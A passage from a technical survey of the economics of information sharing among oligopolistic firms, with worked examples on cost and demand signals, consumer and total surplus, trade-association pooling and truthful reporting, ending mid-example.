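Clarke's inference that firms that pool information are colluding fails wherever firms gain from pooling while still competing. They gain if they set prices for substitute products, if they set quantities for products that are different enough, or if their costs rise steeply enough. A trade association in any of these markets has a reason other than collusion to circulate its members' figures.

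Kirby found that even in Clarke's own setting, where products are identical and unit costs are constant, a pool can hold together although its members would be better off without it. Suppose ten quantity-setting firms have signals as imprecise as those in the two-firm example. Each earns 0.0118 if nobody pools and 0.0075 if everybody does. But nobody leaves the pool, because a firm that left alone would earn only 0.0071, as the other nine would go on sharing and it would have to do without their data. With these signals, the same holds for any number of firms from five upwards. Such a pool needs some outside push to start, since firms that are not sharing have no reason to begin. Its existence today would therefore be weak evidence of collusion, though how it began would still need explaining.

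Kirby notes that government agencies, rather than trade associations, often publish industry statistics, and suggests that this may be a way of forcing firms to share information for the benefit of consumers.

She also proposes firms' output as a better test for collusion than the existence of an exchange, because only collusion lowers average output. At γ = 0.5, two quantity-setters produce 0.4m each on average whether or not they pool their information, and m/3 each if they act as one monopolist. An authority would need good estimates of m and of costs to tell competition from collusion. This is a serious obstacle because, according to *The Pros and Cons*, statistical studies of collusion are sensitive to how the researcher specifies the model.

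Laboratory experiments offer a cleaner comparison because the experimenter knows demand and costs. In *The impact of information sharing opportunities on market outcomes*, Cason ran 15 sessions in which pairs of subjects decided whether to share information and then set prices. He matched them with new partners in every period so that they could not build up an understanding with a particular rival. When the unknown was demand, prices were on average closer to the competitive prediction than to the collusive one, whether the products were substitutes or complements. Collusive prices appeared after sharing only when the products were complements and the unknown was a cost. The subjects seemed to learn the best sharing decision by trial and error, without working out the theory. The experiment supports the models under their own assumptions, but it leaves out the repeated contact that members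 of a trade association have with the same rivals year after year.

Firms that compete on price share information because it raises their profits, even when they are not colluding, and their customers are usually worse off. In *The Pros and Cons*, Vives therefore advises authorities that are not worried about collusion to be lenient where firms compete on quantity and tough where they compete on price.

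That advice requires knowing which kind of competition a market has. An OECD report on information sharing gives electricity generation and some commodity markets as examples of quantity competition. Other markets are harder to classify. Vives gives the example of a small town's filling stations, which compete on price from day to day but on capacity and location over the years. The same exchange of demand forecasts could therefore harm drivers this month but help them over a decade. Vives thinks critics exaggerate the difficulty of telling the two kinds of competition apart, but he too makes an exception to his rule for price competition, for information about costs.

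## 1984–1986: information about a firm's own costs reverses it again

In the models so far, both firms faced the same unknown demand, so one firm's good news was also good news for its rival. News about a firm's own production cost is different because it leaves the rival's costs unchanged. If one fishing crew finds a way to burn less fuel and a second crew hears about it, the second crew learns only that its rival will land more fish and push the price down, so it does best to land less itself. This supports the price, so the first crew benefits when the news gets out.

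Fried (1984), in *Incentives for Information Production and Disclosure in a Duopolistic Environment*, studied two firms that are unsure of each other's costs and concluded that disclosure generally benefits both. Li found that quantity-setting firms keep their signals of common demand to themselves, but that full revelation is the only equilibrium when the unknown is specific to each firm. Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, compared quantity and price competition. With private costs, sharing is a dominant strategy for two quantity-setters and concealing is a dominant strategy for two price-setters, the opposite of the results for common demand.

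### Quantity-setters share

This example uses the same two-firm market with γ = 0.5, but now everyone knows demand. Firm i's unit cost is a publicly known average plus c_i, a random departure with variance 1. The two departures are independent, and each firm knows its own exactly.

Let x_i be the amount by which firm i's output departs from its average. If costs are private, firm 1 knows nothing about firm 2's cost and expects it to produce its average output. Firm 1 then responds only to its own cost, so x_1 = −c_1/2. If the firms share, each can work out what the other will do, and

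x_i = −½(c_i + γx_j)

holds for both. Solving the two equations gives

x_i = (−2c_i + γc_j) / (4 − γ²) = −0.533c_i + 0.133c_j

A quantity-setter's profit from its information is again the variance of its output, which is 0.25 when firms keep their costs private and 0.533² + 0.133² = 0.3022 when they share them.

| Costs of firms 1 and 2, relative to average | Outputs if private | Outputs if shared |
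| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and −1 | +0.50 and +0.50 | +0.40 and +0.40 |
| −1 and 0 | +0.50 and 0 | +0.53 and −0.13 |
| −1 and +1 | +0.50 and −0.50 | +0.67 and −0.67 |

When firms share cost information, the one with the cost advantage expands and the other contracts, whereas sharing demand signals made them expand and contract together.

Disclosure can also hurt firm 1, because its rival expands on learning that firm 1's cost is high. The rival's average output doesn't change, but it produces less when firm 1 has the most to sell and more when firm 1 has the least, so firm 1 gains on average. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, makes the same point by showing that disclosure increases the variance of a firm's output.

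The profits under unilateral disclosure are as follows, with firm 1's first in each pair.

| Quantity competition, private costs | Firm 2 conceals | Firm 2 discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 conceals | 0.2500, 0.2500 | 0.2678, 0.2844 |
| Firm 1 discloses | 0.2844, 0.2678 | 0.3022, 0.3022 |

Firm 1 gains 0.0344 by disclosing its cost, whatever firm 2 does. This gain is the rival-information effect, which is now positive for quantity-setters. Firm 1 also gains 0.0178 from learning firm 2's cost, so there is no prisoner's dilemma and the firms need no agreement to share.

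With demand signals, quantity-setters gained from pooling only if their products were different enough. With costs, the gain from sharing is

γ²(12 − γ²) / [4(4 − γ²)²]

per firm, which is positive for any related products and grows as they become closer. At γ = 1, profit more than doubles, from 0.25 to 0.5556. Because γ appears only as a square, it makes no difference whether the products are substitutes or complements. Nor does it matter how well the firms know their own costs. If each has only a noisy estimate with weight g, every figure shrinks in proportion to g.

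These results hold only if firms report truthfully, but a firm that sets quantities would like its rival to underestimate its cost.

The result also depends on every firm staying in the market. Jansen (2012), in *Beyond the Need to Boast*, found that when unequal firms compete by choosing quantities, an efficient firm may prefer to hide its cost if a rival might stop producing. Suppose the products are identical, the price is 10 minus total output, and firm 2's unit cost is 6. Firm 1's unit cost is 0 or 4 with equal chance. If firm 2 doesn't know which, it expects too much competition to make a profit, so it produces nothing, and firm 1 earns 25 or 9, an average of 17. If firm 1 discloses its cost, firm 2 still stays out when that cost is 0 but enters when it is 4. Firm 1's average profit then falls to 16.06, because revealing a high cost brings in a competitor and revealing a low cost can't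 reduce firm 2's output below zero.

### Price-setters conceal

Suppose the same two firms now set prices. A café that finds a cheaper coffee supplier will lower its prices somewhat. If the café next door hears about the new supplier, it will expect the price cut and lower its own prices too, keeping some of the customers the first café would have won. When the first café's costs are high, sharing that information helps it, because the neighbour raises its prices. But the café sells most when its costs are low, so the harm outweighs the help.

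A price-setter's best price changes by half of the change in its own cost, plus γ/2 times the change it expects in its rival's price. If costs are private, a café whose cost falls by 1 cuts its price by 0.50, so its margin (price minus unit cost) rises by 0.50. If the neighbour knows about the fall, the café cuts its price by 0.53, the neighbour cuts by 0.13 although its own cost is unchanged, and the café's margin rises by only 0.47. A price-setter's profit from information is the variance of its margin divided by 0.75. Darrough explains that disclosure makes the margin vary less, so profit falls.

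| Price competition, private costs | Firm 2 conceals | Firm 2 discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 conceals | 0.3333, 0.3333 | 0.3570, 0.2904 |
| Firm 1 discloses | 0.2904, 0.3570 | 0.3141, 0.3141 |

Firm 1 loses 0.0430 by disclosing its own cost and gains only 0.0237 by learning firm 2's. Both firms are therefore better off if neither discloses, and Darrough notes that they would reject even a binding agreement to share.

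An exception arises when costs tend to rise and fall together, so that each firm's cost is partly news about the other's. Sakai (2016), in *Information Exchanges among Firms and Their Welfare Implications (Part Ⅲ)*, gives the condition for sharing to raise two price-setters' joint profit:

γρ > (4 − 3γ²) / [2(2 − γ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between their costs. At γ = 0.5 no correlation is high enough. At γ = 0.9 the correlation must exceed 0.73, and below γ = 0.78 or so the condition never holds.

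### Common and private, not demand and cost

Darrough points out that the results differ according to whether the unknown is common to the firms or private to each, though economists often summarise them as a contrast between demand and cost. If two bakeries buy flour at the same uncertain market price, sharing forecasts of that price works like sharing forecasts of demand.

Whether a private unknown concerns demand or cost can matter to price-setters, though according to Sakai it makes no difference to quantity-setters. Amir, Jin and Troege (2010), in *Robust results on the sharing of firm-specific information*, found that price-setters reveal private information about demand and hide only private information about costs. Suppose each café knows how many extra customers it will attract at any given prices, and these numbers are independent with variance 1. A café expecting more customers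 wants to charge more, and a neighbour who knows this charges more too. Sharing then raises each café's profit from 0.1875 to 0.2267. News that a café's costs are low would instead make its neighbour cut prices.

### Total surplus and consumers part ways

Carl Shapiro's *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (1986) found that when firms set quantities and demand is linear, sharing cost information raises profits and total surplus but lowers consumer surplus. In the example, these effects go in the same directions when firms set quantities, but all three measures fall when firms set prices.

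| γ = 0.5, private costs | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, costs private | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.7500 |
| Quantities, costs shared | 0.3022 | 0.2311 | 0.8356 |
| Prices, costs private | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 1.0000 |
| Prices, costs shared | 0.3141 | 0.3081 | 0.9363 |

Shapiro attributes the rise in total surplus to low-cost firms winning a larger share of the market and to total output varying less. In the earlier table of outputs, when one firm's cost is 1 below average and the other's is 1 above, sharing shifts 0.17 more units from the high-cost firm to the low-cost one. Each of those units costs 2 less to make, which saves 0.33. When both costs are 1 below average, total output rises by 0.8 with sharing and by 1.0 without it.

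Buyers lose because output varies less. Suppose the price is 10 minus the quantity sold. If buyers get 4 units in one month and 6 in the next, their surplus (half the square of the quantity) is 8 and then 18, an average of 13. If they get 5 units every month, it is 12.5. Buyers gain more from a cheap month, when they buy a lot, than they lose in an expensive one. This depends on the shape of demand. If each extra unit lowered the price by much less than the one before, buyers could prefer steady output.

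| Effect of sharing on total surplus | Quantity competition | Price competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in how much output goes to the cheaper producer | +0.0667 | −0.0889 |
| Outputs vary less | +0.0189 | +0.0252 |
| Net change | +0.0856 | −0.0637 |

Consumers lose exactly the amounts in the second row. Society gains from steadier output because buyers value each extra unit less than the last, but the firms collect both that gain and what buyers lose. Under price competition, the first row is negative because a rival that knows about a firm's cost advantage matches part of its price cut, so the lower-cost firm wins fewer customers.

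In both columns, therefore, the firms' own choices about sharing are good for total surplus. Quantity-setters share, which raises it, and price-setters conceal, which keeps it from falling. Amir and colleagues proved that private incentives match total surplus in this way for firm-specific information in general, with unequal firms, any mixture of substitutes and complements, and any distribution of the unknowns. An authority that cares about total surplus could leave the decision to the firms.

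An authority that cares only about consumers would reach a different verdict, because Sakai finds that with two firms and private information, sharing lowers consumer surplus in all four cases, whether firms set quantities or prices and whether the unknown is demand or cost. By contrast, when quantity-setters pooled signals of common demand, consumer surplus and total surplus both rose. Sakai notes that producers could compensate consumers for their loss. When two quantity-setters share cost information, they gain 0.1044 between them and buyers lose 0.0189, so the firms could easily afford to compensate buyers, but sharing the information doesn't oblige them to.

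The conflict can disappear in large industries. Sakai shows that with at least ten quantity-setting firms, consumers can gain from the sharing of cost information if the products are moderately close substitutes and the firms' costs are positively correlated. At γ = 0.5, the correlation must exceed about 0.79 with ten firms, 0.22 with 20 and 0.06 with 50. Shapiro's conclusion about consumers still holds for markets with only a few firms.

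### A trade association that nobody wants to leave

Shapiro also studied which firms would join a trade association that exchanges cost data. A group might do better by leaving the others out, so he looked for the core, the set of arrangements that no group of firms could improve on by breaking away. With linear demand and quantity competition, the only arrangement in the core is an exchange that covers the whole industry.

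Adding a third firm to the example shows why. Each pair of products has γ = 0.5, and only members of the exchange see its data.

| Who exchanges costs | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | – | 0.2500 |
| Two firms | 0.3022 | 0.2500 |
| All three | 0.3333 | – |

Two firms that exclude the third earn less than they would if it joined, because they lack its data and it cannot adjust to theirs. If a firm leaves on its own, its profit falls to 0.25. So no group gains by leaving the full exchange, and under any smaller exchange all three firms have a reason to form a single one.

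Clarke's inference of collusion therefore fails here too, because competing quantity-setters would agree to share cost information anyway. But two price-setters with independent costs lose by sharing this information, so if they still share it, collusion is a more plausible explanation than it would be among quantity-setters.

### When firms must pay to learn their costs

So far we have assumed that each firm knows its own cost for free. In practice, learning it may require paying for accounting systems, trials or engineering studies, and how much a firm spends can depend on whether it will share the result. Ganuza and Jansen (2009), in *Too Much Information Sharing?*, asked whether this changes the conclusion about how sharing affects consumers.

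In their model, an authority first decides whether to allow sharing. Two firms that sell identical products and compete on quantity then choose whether to share. Next they pay to learn their own costs, exchange whatever they promised to, and set their outputs. Sharing is still a dominant strategy for both firms, and it makes learning more valuable. A firm that conceals changes its output by half of any cost change, so learning its cost exactly is worth 1/4 of the cost's variance. A firm that shares changes its output by two thirds of the cost change, because its rival adjusts output in the opposite direction, so learning is worth 4/9 of the variance.

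In the simplest version, a firm either learns its cost exactly for a fixed fee or learns nothing. With a variance of 1, allowing sharing has these effects:

| Fee for learning | Firms that conceal | Firms that share | Change in consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.25 | learn | learn | −0.139 |
| 0.25 to 0.444 | do not learn | learn | +0.111 |
| Above 0.444 | do not learn | do not learn | 0 |

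In the middle range, firms learn nothing if sharing is banned, so consumers lose the variation in output that benefits them. (The 2009 version describes consumers as unaffected in the first row too, but its formulas imply the loss shown.) So the case for a ban fails when learning is expensive enough that firms would do it only if they could share.

Firms can usually learn a little more or a little less, so whether consumers lose from sharing depends on how quickly the cost of learning rises. With identical products, sharing cuts consumer surplus for a given level of knowledge from 0.25g to 0.111g. The weight g would have to rise by a factor of 2.25 to make up for this, but the reward for a higher g rises by a factor of only 1.78. If the cost of learning grows with the square of g, then g also rises by a factor of 1.78, and consumers still lose about a fifth of their surplus from the firms'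 information.

Consumers lose less from sharing when products are less similar. At γ = 0.5, g has to rise by only 8 per cent to make up for the sharing. With the same squared cost it rises by 14 per cent, so consumers gain, as they do in this example whenever γ is below about 0.87. In a 2012 version of their paper, Ganuza and Jansen extend the trade-off to larger oligopolies and again find that either effect can be stronger.

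Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) reach a similar conclusion for price competition, where sharing cost information would otherwise hurt everyone. Two firms choose how much to invest in learning their own costs and then compete on price over time. Without an agreement to share, they learn less than would be best for their joint profit or for society. An agreement leads them to learn more, and both consumer surplus and total surplus rise.

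## 1990–2015: one theory behind the reversals

By 1990 economists knew of markets in which firms gain by sharing information and markets in which they lose, but they had no common explanation. Raith (1996), in *Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly*, complained that models that looked alike often gave opposite results. For example, firms that set quantities hide their forecasts of common demand but share their costs, a difference economists attributed to costs being private. Yet in many models these firms still share their costs when those costs are almost perfectly correlated, and perfectly correlated costs are equivalent to a common unknown. On the usual explanation, the gain from sharing would have to jump to a loss exactly at perfect correlation, which makes no economic sense.

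Raith's answer, which began as a diploma thesis in Bonn, was one model that contains nearly all the earlier ones as special cases.

### One formula for profit

In this model firm i chooses an action x_i, which is either a quantity or a price, and earns

(m + kτ_i − δx_i − εX_i) × x_i

where X_i is the total of its rivals' actions. The unknown that affects firm i is τ_i, and k is 1 if it concerns demand and −1 if it concerns cost. The term in brackets is the firm's margin if it sets a quantity and its sales if it sets a price. The firm's own action lowers this term at the rate δ, and its rivals' actions lower it at the rate ε. Actions are strategic substitutes if ε is positive and strategic complements if it is negative.

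The direction of the results depends only on the ratio ε/δ. In the two-firm market, this ratio is γ under quantity competition and −γ under price competition. It can be low either because products are distinctive or, as in Kirby's model, because costs rise quickly.

As in the two-firm market, information doesn't change a firm's mean action and affects its average profit only through the variance of that action. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, therefore write the difference in a firm's average profit between any two patterns of sharing as δ times the change in the variance of its action. Sharing helps a firm exactly when it makes the firm's action vary more.

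### What firms know about themselves

Raith sorted the earlier models by what each firm's signal reveals.

- With a common value, every firm faces the same unknown and has a noisy signal of it, like ice-cream vans with different weather forecasts.
- With independent values, each firm has its own unknown, and neither the unknowns nor the errors in the signals are related. Two farmers in distant valleys, each guessing at next year's harvest, are in this position.
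- With perfect signals, each firm knows its own τ_i exactly. A café knows its own coffee bill to the penny, and its neighbour's bill may or may not be similar.

Earlier authors had treated the perfect-signal models as models of private values. Raith argued that sharing pays in most models of uncertain cost only because firms in them know their own costs with certainty.

This removes the jump. Suppose two firms that set quantities sell identical products and know their own costs exactly, as in the earlier example, but their costs are now correlated.

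| Correlation of costs | Profit if private | Profit if shared | Gain from sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.5556 | 0.3056 |
| 0.5 | 0.1600 | 0.3333 | 0.1733 |
| 0.9 | 0.1189 | 0.1556 | 0.0367 |
| 1 | 0.1111 | 0.1111 | 0 |

The gain from sharing cost information shrinks smoothly to zero as firms' costs become more alike, because a firm whose costs match its rival's already knows both. The loss from pooling noisy signals of a common unknown also shrinks to zero as the noise disappears. In both limits, firms have nothing to tell each other, and Novshek and Sonnenschein's result holds.

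### Two things a rival can learn

When a firm discloses its signal, its rivals may learn about that firm's profit function, their own, or both. Raith explains the incentive to disclose by how each kind of learning affects the disclosing firm's profit.

A firm always gains from teaching rivals about its own profit function. This is why firms that set quantities gained from revealing their costs, and firms that set prices gained from revealing private demand. In both cases, the rivals' reaction helps the firm when it has the most to gain.

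A firm gains from telling rivals about their own profit functions only if actions are strategic complements. Informed rivals follow market conditions more closely, and the firm that informed them does too, so their actions become more alike. A firm that sets prices wants its rivals to charge more when demand is strong, but a firm that sets quantities doesn't want them to produce more.

The two-firm example with common demand shows both effects. Suppose g = 1/2 and only firm 1 discloses its signal. Suppose first that firm 2 uses this signal only to predict firm 1's action and still judges demand by its own signal. Then suppose firm 2 also uses firm 1's signal to improve its estimate of demand.

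| Change in firm 1's profit | Firm 2 predicts firm 1 better | Firm 2 judges demand better | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, γ = 1 | +0.0450 | −0.0694 | −0.0244 |
| Quantities, γ = 0.5 | +0.0101 | −0.0289 | −0.0188 |
| Prices, γ = 0.5 | +0.0056 | +0.0141 | +0.0197 |

When a firm shares what it knows about demand, its rivals judge demand better and can better predict what the firm will do. The rival-information effects in the earlier sections are the sum of these two changes. Quantity-setters conceal because they lose more from the first than they gain from the second. Price-setters gain from both, so they disclose.

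With independent values or perfect signals, a firm's signal tells its rivals nothing new about their own profit functions. The only remaining effect of disclosure is the gain from being predictable, so the firm shares its signal whether it sets quantities or prices. This covers quantity-setters with private costs or private demand, and price-setters with private demand. It also covers complementary products, since the gain does not depend on the sign of ε. When the unknown is common, complementary products reverse the sign of ε and therefore the firm's decision. Price-setters with uncertain private costs need separate treatment because their profit does not fit the formula above.

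Raith also showed that sharing information doesn't always make firms' actions more alike, as economists had often assumed. It does when the information is about an unknown the firms have in common. But when two firms that compete by setting quantities learn each other's costs, their quantities move further apart, and this makes them better off.

### Pooling among many firms

Under a pooling agreement, each firm also receives its rivals' signals. With independent values or perfect signals, pooling therefore raises profits for any number of firms. With a common value and n firms, pooling always raises profits if the ratio ε/δ is below 2/(n + 1), and never does if it is above 2/(√n + 1). Between these two values, it raises profits if the signals are noisy enough.

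| Number of firms | Always pays below | Never pays above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Under price competition with substitute products the ratio is negative, so pooling pays however many firms take part.

When firms set quantities, with γ = 0.5 and g = 1/2, pooling their signals raises each firm's profit from 0.0800 to 0.0833 if there are three firms, but lowers it from 0.0661 to 0.0653 if there are four. Each additional signal improves a firm's estimate of demand by less than the one before, while each additional rival in the pool expands output whenever the firm does, which pushes down the firm's price.

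### The signs in one table

The next table gives the effect of pooling in a market with two firms and substitute products. The thresholds for γ apply to signals with g = 1/2.

| Firms set | Unknown | Profits | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities | Common demand or cost | + if γ is below 0.73, otherwise − | + | + |
| Quantities | Private demand or cost | + | − | + |
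| Prices | Common demand | + | − | − if γ is below 0.69, otherwise + |
| Prices | Common cost | + | + if γ is below 0.69, otherwise − | + |
| Prices | Private demand | + | − | + |
| Prices | Private cost | − | − | − |

The row for price-setters with a common cost is new. Suppose two bakeries have different forecasts of the price of flour. If flour turns out more expensive than one of them expected, the other probably forecast a higher price and charges more for its bread. The bakery that underestimated the price then wins customers when they are least profitable to serve. Pooling the forecasts prevents this, and at γ = 0.5 it raises each firm's profit from 0.0272 to 0.0988. Bread prices also follow the price of flour more closely, so consumer surplus rises from 0.1633 to 0.1975.

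In the rows with private unknowns, the signs for total surplus also hold in larger markets, because Amir and colleagues proved them for oligopolies in general.

According to Currarini and Feri, a 1995 report by Kühn and Vives on European industry treated information sharing as evidence of collusion where competing firms would have no incentive to share. That approach is hard to apply because an authority usually sees only that firms exchange data. To find the right row, it must also know whether the firms compete on price or quantity and whether the unknown is common to them. Three of the six rows also require an estimate of γ, and the sign of the effect on consumers or total surplus can change between γ = 0.68 and γ = 0.70. Real data also tend to fit more than one row, because last month's sales figures reflect both the state of the whole market and one firm's own luck.

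### The variety effect

Three of the signs that depend on γ or differ between rows have a common source in what an uneven mix of products does to total surplus. Let S be the total output of the two firms and D the difference between their outputs. With the buyer's benefit function from the first section and costless production, total surplus is

aS − (1 + γ)S²/4 − (1 − γ)D²/4

The last term is the variety effect, the loss from an uneven mix. At γ = 0.5, four units split three to one are worth 0.5 less than four units split evenly. If the products are identical, the split doesn't matter and the term is zero.

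Under price competition, the variety effect is largest for close substitutes. A gap between the two prices changes D by the gap divided by (1 − γ), so the loss is the square of the gap divided by 4(1 − γ). The loss from a given price gap is therefore five times as large at γ = 0.9 as at γ = 0.5. Pooling forecasts of common demand closes the gap, which is why total surplus rises when price-setters with close substitutes pool their forecasts.

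Buyers can gain from price gaps because they buy more of whichever product is cheaper. Consumer surplus contains the last term with a plus sign, while the firms' profits contain it with a minus sign and twice the weight. When bakeries misjudge the price of flour, their customers get bargains. At γ = 0.9, pooling the bakeries' forecasts ends the bargains and cuts consumer surplus from 0.6024 to 0.2900.

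When the unknown is private, an uneven mix can be desirable because one product is cheaper to make or more popular than the other. In the earlier example, where firms set quantities and have private costs, sharing widens the gap between their outputs. This lowers total surplus by 0.049 through the variety effect, but shifting output to the cheaper producer saves 0.167.

### Price-setters' costs, corrected

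A price-setter's cost affects its profit in two ways. It changes the margin on each sale, and therefore how much the firm gains when it wins a customer because of its rival's price. Raith treated this case separately and called it a counterexample to the belief that firms with strategic complements gain whenever their actions become more alike. When two price-setters share information about their costs, their prices become more alike, but their profits fall.

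It helps to treat the margin as the firm's action. If firm 1's cost falls by 1 and its margin stays the same, its price falls by 1 and it takes customers from firm 2, so the lower cost works like extra demand for firm 1 and lost demand for firm 2. At γ = 0.5, if firm 2 learned of the lower cost, it would cut its margin by 0.25 because of its lost demand and raise it by 0.12 because firm 1 now earns a higher margin, a net cut of 0.13. Disclosure therefore moves the firms' margins apart, which hurts firms whose actions are complements.

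Raith also claimed that a price-setter, which conceals its costs when there are two firms, may want to disclose them when there are many. Jin (2000), in *A Comment on "A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly"*, found an error in this claim and showed that concealing is the dominant strategy. Hornig and Stadler independently reached the same conclusion in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*.

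Their proof comes down to an inequality. Let b be the sales a firm loses when it raises its price by one unit, and d the sales it gains when one rival does so. Disclosing a cost signal lowers the firm's profit whenever

4b(2b + d) > (n − 1)d(4b + 3d)

If all firms raised their prices together, each would sell less, so (n − 1)d is smaller than b. The right-hand side is then less than 4b² + 3bd, and the left-hand side is 8b² + 4bd, so the inequality holds for any number of firms.

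In the two-firm example at γ = 0.5, a firm that discloses its cost loses 0.0430. With γ unchanged, the loss falls to 0.0347 in a market of ten firms and 0.0048 in a market of a hundred. Hornig and Stadler think this loss explains why firms rarely reveal their costs and why an innovator should hide a cheaper production process when its patent protection is weak. Their explanation applies only to price competition, because under the same model of information, firms that compete on quantity have a reason to publicise low costs.

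### Prices that cannot fall below zero

Vives and others accepted occasional negative prices in their models because such prices are rare when uncertainty is small. Lagerlöf (2003), in *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price*, objected that the firms these models describe often face a great deal of uncertainty, and worked out what changes if the price cannot fall below zero.

Suppose two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to make, and a is 15 or 5 with equal chance. If the firms know a, each produces 5 in the strong market and 1.67 in the weak one. If they don't know a and the price can be negative, each produces 3.33. But if the price cannot fall below zero, each produces 5, as it would if it knew the market was strong. The price is then zero in the weak market, and a firm that produced a little less would still earn nothing there, so only the strong market affects its choice. Lagerlöf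 calls this the boldness effect.

The figures below include the part of surplus that depends on average demand.

| | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand unknown, price may be negative | 11.11 | 22.22 | 44.44 |
| Demand unknown, price stops at zero | 12.50 | 31.25 | 56.25 |
| Demand known | 13.89 | 27.78 | 55.56 |

In the standard model, telling both firms the state of demand raises total surplus from 44.44 to 55.56. If the price cannot fall below zero, the same information lowers total surplus from 56.25 to 55.56. The firms still gain from it, but their customers lose the free goods they would have received when the firms, not knowing that demand was low, produced too much.

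Lagerlöf's result requires a product that is very cheap to make, because higher production costs make firms less willing to risk a glut. In this example, a unit cost above about 0.16 restores the usual result. With two firms and average demand of 10, no degree of uncertainty produces Lagerlöf's result at a unit cost above about 0.6. In the model, the two firms both learn the same fact rather than trade different signals. Lagerlöf credits Malueg and Tsutsui with an earlier numerical example in which information sharing itself lowers total surplus in this way.

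The floor can also make the outcome unpredictable, even for an economist who knows everything about demand, costs and information in the market. If a is 12.6 or 7.4, there are two equilibria. Each firm produces 3.33 if it expects the other to produce 3.33, and 4.2 if it expects the other to produce 4.2. In the second equilibrium, the price is zero when demand is weak, so neither firm gains by cutting its output alone.

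### Agreements between pairs of firms

In the models so far, firms can share only through an industry-wide exchange or by disclosing to everyone. Managers can also make private deals, and Currarini and Feri (2007) study which of these would last. They call a set of deals pairwise stable if no firm wants to cancel one of its deals and no two firms without a deal both want one. In their model, firms set quantities and face a common unknown. Raith's results suggest that firms selling close substitutes would not share in such a market.

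They found that with enough firms and sufficiently correlated signals, some pair of firms will share even if the products are identical. If eight firms have signals as imprecise as those in the two-firm example and none of them shares, each earns 0.01653. If two of them exchange signals, they earn 0.01662 each and the other six earn 0.01539. In a market of seven or fewer firms, the pair would earn less by sharing.

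When two firms share information with each other, both can better estimate demand and predict what the other firms will do. The drawback is that the two become more predictable to each other, but the other firms learn nothing. Predicting the outsiders is worth more when there are more of them. Having more firms in an industry therefore weakens the case for an industry-wide pool but strengthens the case for a private deal between two firms.

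A deal can also leave someone out. Take three firms with fairly close products (γ = 0.8) and precise signals (g = 0.9).

| Who shares | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.0761 | 0.0761 | 0.0761 |
| Firms 1 and 2 | 0.0764 | 0.0764 | 0.0730 |
| Firm 1 with each of the others | 0.0758 | 0.0741 | 0.0741 |
| All three with one another | 0.0744 | 0.0744 | 0.0744 |

Firms 1 and 2 gain by sharing with each other. Firm 3 would like to join, but firms 1 and 2 would each lose by sharing with it. The deal mainly affects firm 3, which loses 4 per cent, while firms 1 and 2 gain 0.4 per cent.

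Currarini and Feri also proved that with three or more firms, a set of deals linking every pair is always pairwise stable. In the three-firm example, every firm then earns less than it would if nobody shared, but a firm that cancelled one of its deals would earn even less. In the market of eight, profits would fall from 0.0165 to 0.0110. The same market can therefore settle with everybody sharing or with only a few firms sharing, and either pattern is weak evidence of whether sharing makes the firms better off.

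The result depends on how firms can leave their sharing agreements. Under pairwise stability, a firm can cancel only one deal at a time, but Currarini and Feri note that in some markets a firm would gain by cancelling all of them at once. The result also depends on how different the products are. In their literature survey, Currarini and Feri describe a three-firm model by Malueg and Tsutsui in which a sharing group smaller than the whole industry can hold together if the products are different enough, but nobody shares if the products are nearly identical.

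### When society benefits from better-informed firms

A statistics office could publish a forecast that both firms can read, instead of the firms pooling their signals. Whether this raises total surplus depends on how the firms' response to the forecast compares with the response that would be best for society.

Total surplus is quadratic in the firms' actions. If it would be highest with each firm changing its action by B* per unit of the forecast, and each firm actually changes it by B, then the forecast changes total surplus in proportion to 2BB* − B². Society therefore benefits from the forecast even when firms respond imperfectly, as long as B has the same sign as B* and is less than twice as large.

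Firms that set quantities respond too little to forecasts of an unknown they share, such as demand. In the two-firm market with γ = 0.5, each firm raises output by 0.4 for every unit rise in forecast demand, when 0.67 would be best for society. Society therefore gets 84 per cent of the forecast's potential value. Firms that set prices also respond too little to forecasts of a common cost. It would be best for society if they passed on any change in cost in full, but at γ = 0.5 they pass on two thirds, which achieves 89 per cent of the forecast's potential value.

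Price-setting firms adjust their prices to a demand forecast, though society would be better off if they didn't. If the good costs nothing to make, the best price for society is zero however strong demand is, so the best response to the forecast, B*, is zero and any adjustment lowers total surplus.

The comparison also works when price-setting firms have private costs, but sharing then affects how each firm responds to two costs, its own and its rival's. Total surplus would be highest if each firm passed on its own cost in full and ignored its rival's. Sharing raises the pass-through of a firm's own cost from 0.50 to 0.53, but it also leads the firm to change its price by 0.13 for every unit of its rival's cost. The harm from responding to the rival's cost exceeds the gain from the higher pass-through, so total surplus falls.

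These calculations assume that both firms see the forecast. Private signals cause a further loss because each firm also acts on errors the other does not share, which adds to the differences in output that cause losses through the variety effect. Two firms that set prices using private forecasts of demand can therefore do more harm than two using a published forecast, if their products are close enough substitutes.

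## From 1990: whether firms report truthfully

The results so far assume that firms decide whether to share information before they learn it, and that they share it truthfully. A trade association with long-term contracts and the right to audit its members might ensure both. Without one, a firm can look at its figures before deciding whether to publish them, and it can publish false ones.

### Deciding after seeing the figures

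In *Strategic Information Revelation* (1990), Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura let players choose what to reveal after receiving their information, but allowed only statements that others could check. They gave conditions under which all players reveal all their information.

An example shows how this happens. Two firms sell identical products and compete on quantity, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Everyone knows that firm 2's unit cost is 3. Firm 1's unit cost is 0, 3 or 6 with equal chance, and only firm 1 knows which. Firm 2's best output is 2 plus a third of the cost it expects firm 1 to have. Firm 1 earns more when firm 2 produces less, so it always wants firm 2 to expect a low cost. The table gives firm 1's profit.

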